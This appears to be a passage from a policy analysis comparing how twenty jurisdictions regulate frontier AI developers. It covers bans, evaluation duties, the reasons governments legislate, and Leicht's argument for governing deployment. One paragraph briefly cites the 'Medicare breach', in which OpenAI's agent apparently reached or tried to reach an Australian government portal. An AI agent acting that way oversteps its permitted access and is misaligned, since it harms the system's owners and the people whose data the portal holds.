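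Prohibitions follow a similar pattern. Ninety target a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Of all these prohibitions, one concerns CBRN weapons and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. None sets a level of capability at which it starts to apply.

These figures suggest that legislators find it easier to extend an existing ban than to write a new one. Criminal law already covers fraud and sexual images of children, so a legislature can add AI-generated versions with a short amendment. Legislatures have no similar tradition of banning a product because of the information it can provide.

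### The puzzle of South Korea's Article 30

According to the paper's abstract, outside the EU "no jurisdiction imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer". But the chapter on evaluation lists two binding provisions that apply to the company that built the model: Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. A later passage also describes South Korea's "assessment and evaluation duties" as binding.

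Article 30 lets the science ministry support voluntary verification and certification of AI, but it only tells companies to try to obtain it before they provide high-impact AI. A company that made a reasonable effort and failed would have complied. The article also concerns only high-impact uses, so it would cover a frontier model only if someone used the model in that way.

The provision is formally binding because it is in a statute, but the abstract describes its effect better. The duty that applies to South Korean frontier models is in Article 32, which the researchers classify as risk assessment. If assessing a model's risks is a kind of evaluation, the abstract's claim is too strong. It is safer to say that, among the twenty, only the EU expressly requires developers to test their models.

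### Limits of the count

A count of provisions measures how much governments have written, so a long document with many sections produces more records than a short, strict one. Twelve of the United Kingdom's 44 provisions are binding, but all twelve are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was bound to do well. They chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, which means the percentages don't describe the world as a whole. They also left out the United States, China, and all defence and national security rules, and may therefore have missed some bans on AI-assisted weapons.

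Language was another difficulty because nobody on the team had a strong command of Korean, Arabic, Hebrew or German, and 98 records came from machine-assisted translations. A language model also helped to extract most of the records. Researchers checked every record, and outside experts reviewed each country.

The study also can't show what companies do in practice. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The dataset records this guidance as soft law, which is legally correct but probably understates its effect. The same applies to every "voluntary" entry in Japan's row of the table.

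### Two other comparisons

CSIS compared nine texts on frontier AI and found that they agree on four basics: developers should write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. But only three of the nine are enacted laws, those of California, New York and Illinois. The rest are a vetoed bill, two pending bills, the EU's voluntary Code, company promises from the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. The study is therefore good evidence that legislators and companies share ideas about what a developer should do, but much weaker evidence that developers have the same legal duties in different places. It also leaves out China, South Korea and Japan.

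A few of its details are also wrong or out of date. It gives January 2027 as the start date for S.B. 53, but the law took effect in January 2026. It also lists a 15-day reporting deadline for Illinois, but the enacted law sets 72 hours.

Prabhakar and colleagues offer a method for scoring a country's AI laws, strategies and budgets as a whole. Evaluators score each item from 1 to 5 and cite the text that supports the score. The items make up 25 criteria in five equally weighted categories. Evaluators can also mark an item "not scorable", which distinguishes missing evidence from a missing rule. The method covers seven countries and the EU, but nobody has published a full set of scores, so it can't yet be used to compare how well they regulate.

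The total score would be a poor guide to frontier AI because safety is only one of the five categories. A country with 1 for safety and 4 for everything else would get the same total score, 3.4, as a country with 5 for safety and 3 for everything else, so the paper recommends looking at the categories first. Unless evaluators choose a wider scope, the method also excludes state and provincial law, so an assessment of the United States would leave out the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

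### Where concern and duty meet

The EU and the three US states all express concern about catastrophic harm and impose duties on the developers who might cause it. The states link the two more closely by including the dangers in their laws' definitions, but the EU's duties are stronger.

South Korea imposes a legal duty but does not name specific catastrophic risks. Schwab and colleagues found that its risk provisions refer to matters such as critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability, but not to CBRN weapons or loss of control.

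The United Kingdom, the US federal government and Japan have all stated concern about dangerous capabilities without imposing legal duties to match. British officials sound far more worried than Japanese ones. Of the three, only the US federal government has shown that it will intervene without a frontier law.

China doesn't fit any of these groups well, because its official warnings and its binding rules cover different things. But Chinese regulators could add tests for dangerous capabilities to their filing system faster than most governments could build one.

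### Why some governments legislate and others don't

Where developers are based appears to be at most a partial explanation for the gap between stated concern and legal duty. The US federal government and China do not impose the most duties, despite the developers based there, yet California, which is also home to developers, was the first US state to act. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding bills in their sample, while several countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. They leave open whether the size of a country's industry is related to its approach. Drafting a bill takes little effort, and none of these has passed.

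Location probably matters more for bargaining power. The EU can threaten to close a market that American companies badly want, but Kenya can't, so the same words in a Kenyan statute would be harder to enforce.

Governments also fear losing investment or access to models, as Britain's business secretary has said. A Canadian expert interviewed for the Schwab study similarly attributed Canada's approach to the government's priority of turning AI research into business. Forethought, a research organisation, calls access to frontier AI the biggest lever middle powers have for keeping their economic and military strength. However, the EU also relies on American models and still legislated, which weakens this explanation. Such fears may weaken enforcement more than they prevent laws.

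A lack of testing capacity does little to explain which jurisdictions impose legal duties. Britain has one of the best government testing teams in the world but doesn't require developers to use it, whereas California imposed duties without creating a testing body. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the Schwab study have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Weak capacity better explains what the laws contain, because a state that can't test models itself will naturally ask companies to do it.

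The most useful explanation may be that governments relied on regulators they already had. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in the study existed before they took on a role in AI. A bank supervisor can immediately require banks to be careful with AI because it already oversees them, but it has no authority over the company that trained the model. This would explain why South Korea's only AI incident channel is for financial firms, and why Britain's binding rules concern online content and crime. It also fits China, where an internet regulator took charge of AI and wrote rules about content.

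Schwab and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and there are exceptions. California's Office of Emergency Services is much older than frontier AI, but it now receives reports about the technology because legislators gave it that job. Old institutions influence where legislatures assign duties, but legislatures can still choose differently.

To explain why existing laws are so alike, CSIS points to the people involved. Yoshua Bengio supported California's S.B. 1047 before he worked on the EU's Code, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the report that Governor Newsom commissioned. CSIS also suggests that S.B. 53 had a "lock-in effect" because its passage gave legislators elsewhere a moderate text that industry could accept.

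### Leicht's case for turning to deployment

Perhaps these countries shouldn't be trying to regulate developers at all. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, an essay from January 2026, argues that countries without frontier developers can't control how American and Chinese companies build AI, and that safety advocates should stop asking them to. His argument runs roughly like this:

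1. A rule about who may enter a market is in practice a rule about development, because a company won't build a separate model for each market.
2. Such rules work best when few politicians are paying attention. AI is now too important for that, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules on its companies.
3. If a rule becomes a real burden, the company can ask Washington for help. European governments have to fear retaliation, so they will enforce only what companies don't much mind.
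4. Advocates who keep pushing for these rules lose influence at home, where they seem to put the world's interests before their own country's.

Leicht would rather these countries defend themselves against criminals who misuse AI and prepare for the possibility that AI moves income from their workers to American companies. Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can lead in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. These proposals are often summarised as governing deployment instead of development, though much of what they recommend is investment and defence rather than law.

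Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these states have already made the change he recommends. The great majority of these states' rules cover how governments, banks and online platforms use AI. That is evidence against the claim that middle powers are busy regulating developers, but it doesn't show whether they should regulate them.

Analysts also disagree about whether EU rules spread beyond the EU. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), published before Leicht's essay, expected the Code to have a global impact. Schwab and colleagues cite two opposing arguments. Christoph (2026) points out that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so varying them by country would be expensive. Both could be right about different duties, since a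 safeguard that a company trains into a model will probably reach users everywhere, while a confidential report to EU regulators helps only those regulators.

The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that, in an analysis of almost 3,000 companies, nearly half of those that mentioned the AI Act in their public disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. But the analysis covered companies' AI use in general, and mentioning the law doesn't show that a company changed a frontier model because of it.

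Since January, the Commission has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is more than one might have expected from Leicht's account. But nobody knows what would happen if it tried to fine them or make them change a model.

The Medicare breach is a harder case for Leicht, because rules for Australian hospitals and ministries that use AI might not have bound OpenAI. Leicht could correctly reply that a better-defended portal would have kept OpenAI's agent out, but the government would still have wanted to know about the attempt.

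Oladimeji raised a different objection in an online forum, writing that Leicht has in mind countries like Canada and the United Kingdom, which have working institutions and enough economic weight to be heard. A government without those would also struggle to carry out Leicht's plan.

Leicht's argument is strongest against duties that burden developers heavily, such as a long wait for approval, and much less convincing against those that are easy to meet. A company that already reports incidents to California and the EU would have little reason to leave Australia over a requirement to send the same report there.

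Leicht's view has also changed. In May 2026, he warned in *Threading the Needle* that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". In the introduction to an interview with Leicht, Reed reports that Leicht now wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That would give them developers of their own to regulate.

### Common misreadings

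Several mistakes make a country's law look stronger or weaker than it is:

- Counting a recital or finding as a duty.
- Treating a strategy or guidance as a law, an easy mistake with China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the White House's AI Action Plan.
- Confusing rules on high-risk uses with rules on frontier models. A reader who does this might think that the EU has postponed its duties for frontier developers, or that South Korea's "high-impact" rules apply to every model above the compute threshold.
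- Assuming that a testing institute implies a duty to be tested.
- Quoting a superseded text, such as New York's RAISE Act as it stood in December 2025.
- Reading a government purchasing rule, such as Japan's, as one for every developer.
- Taking a missing AI law to mean that officials are powerless.
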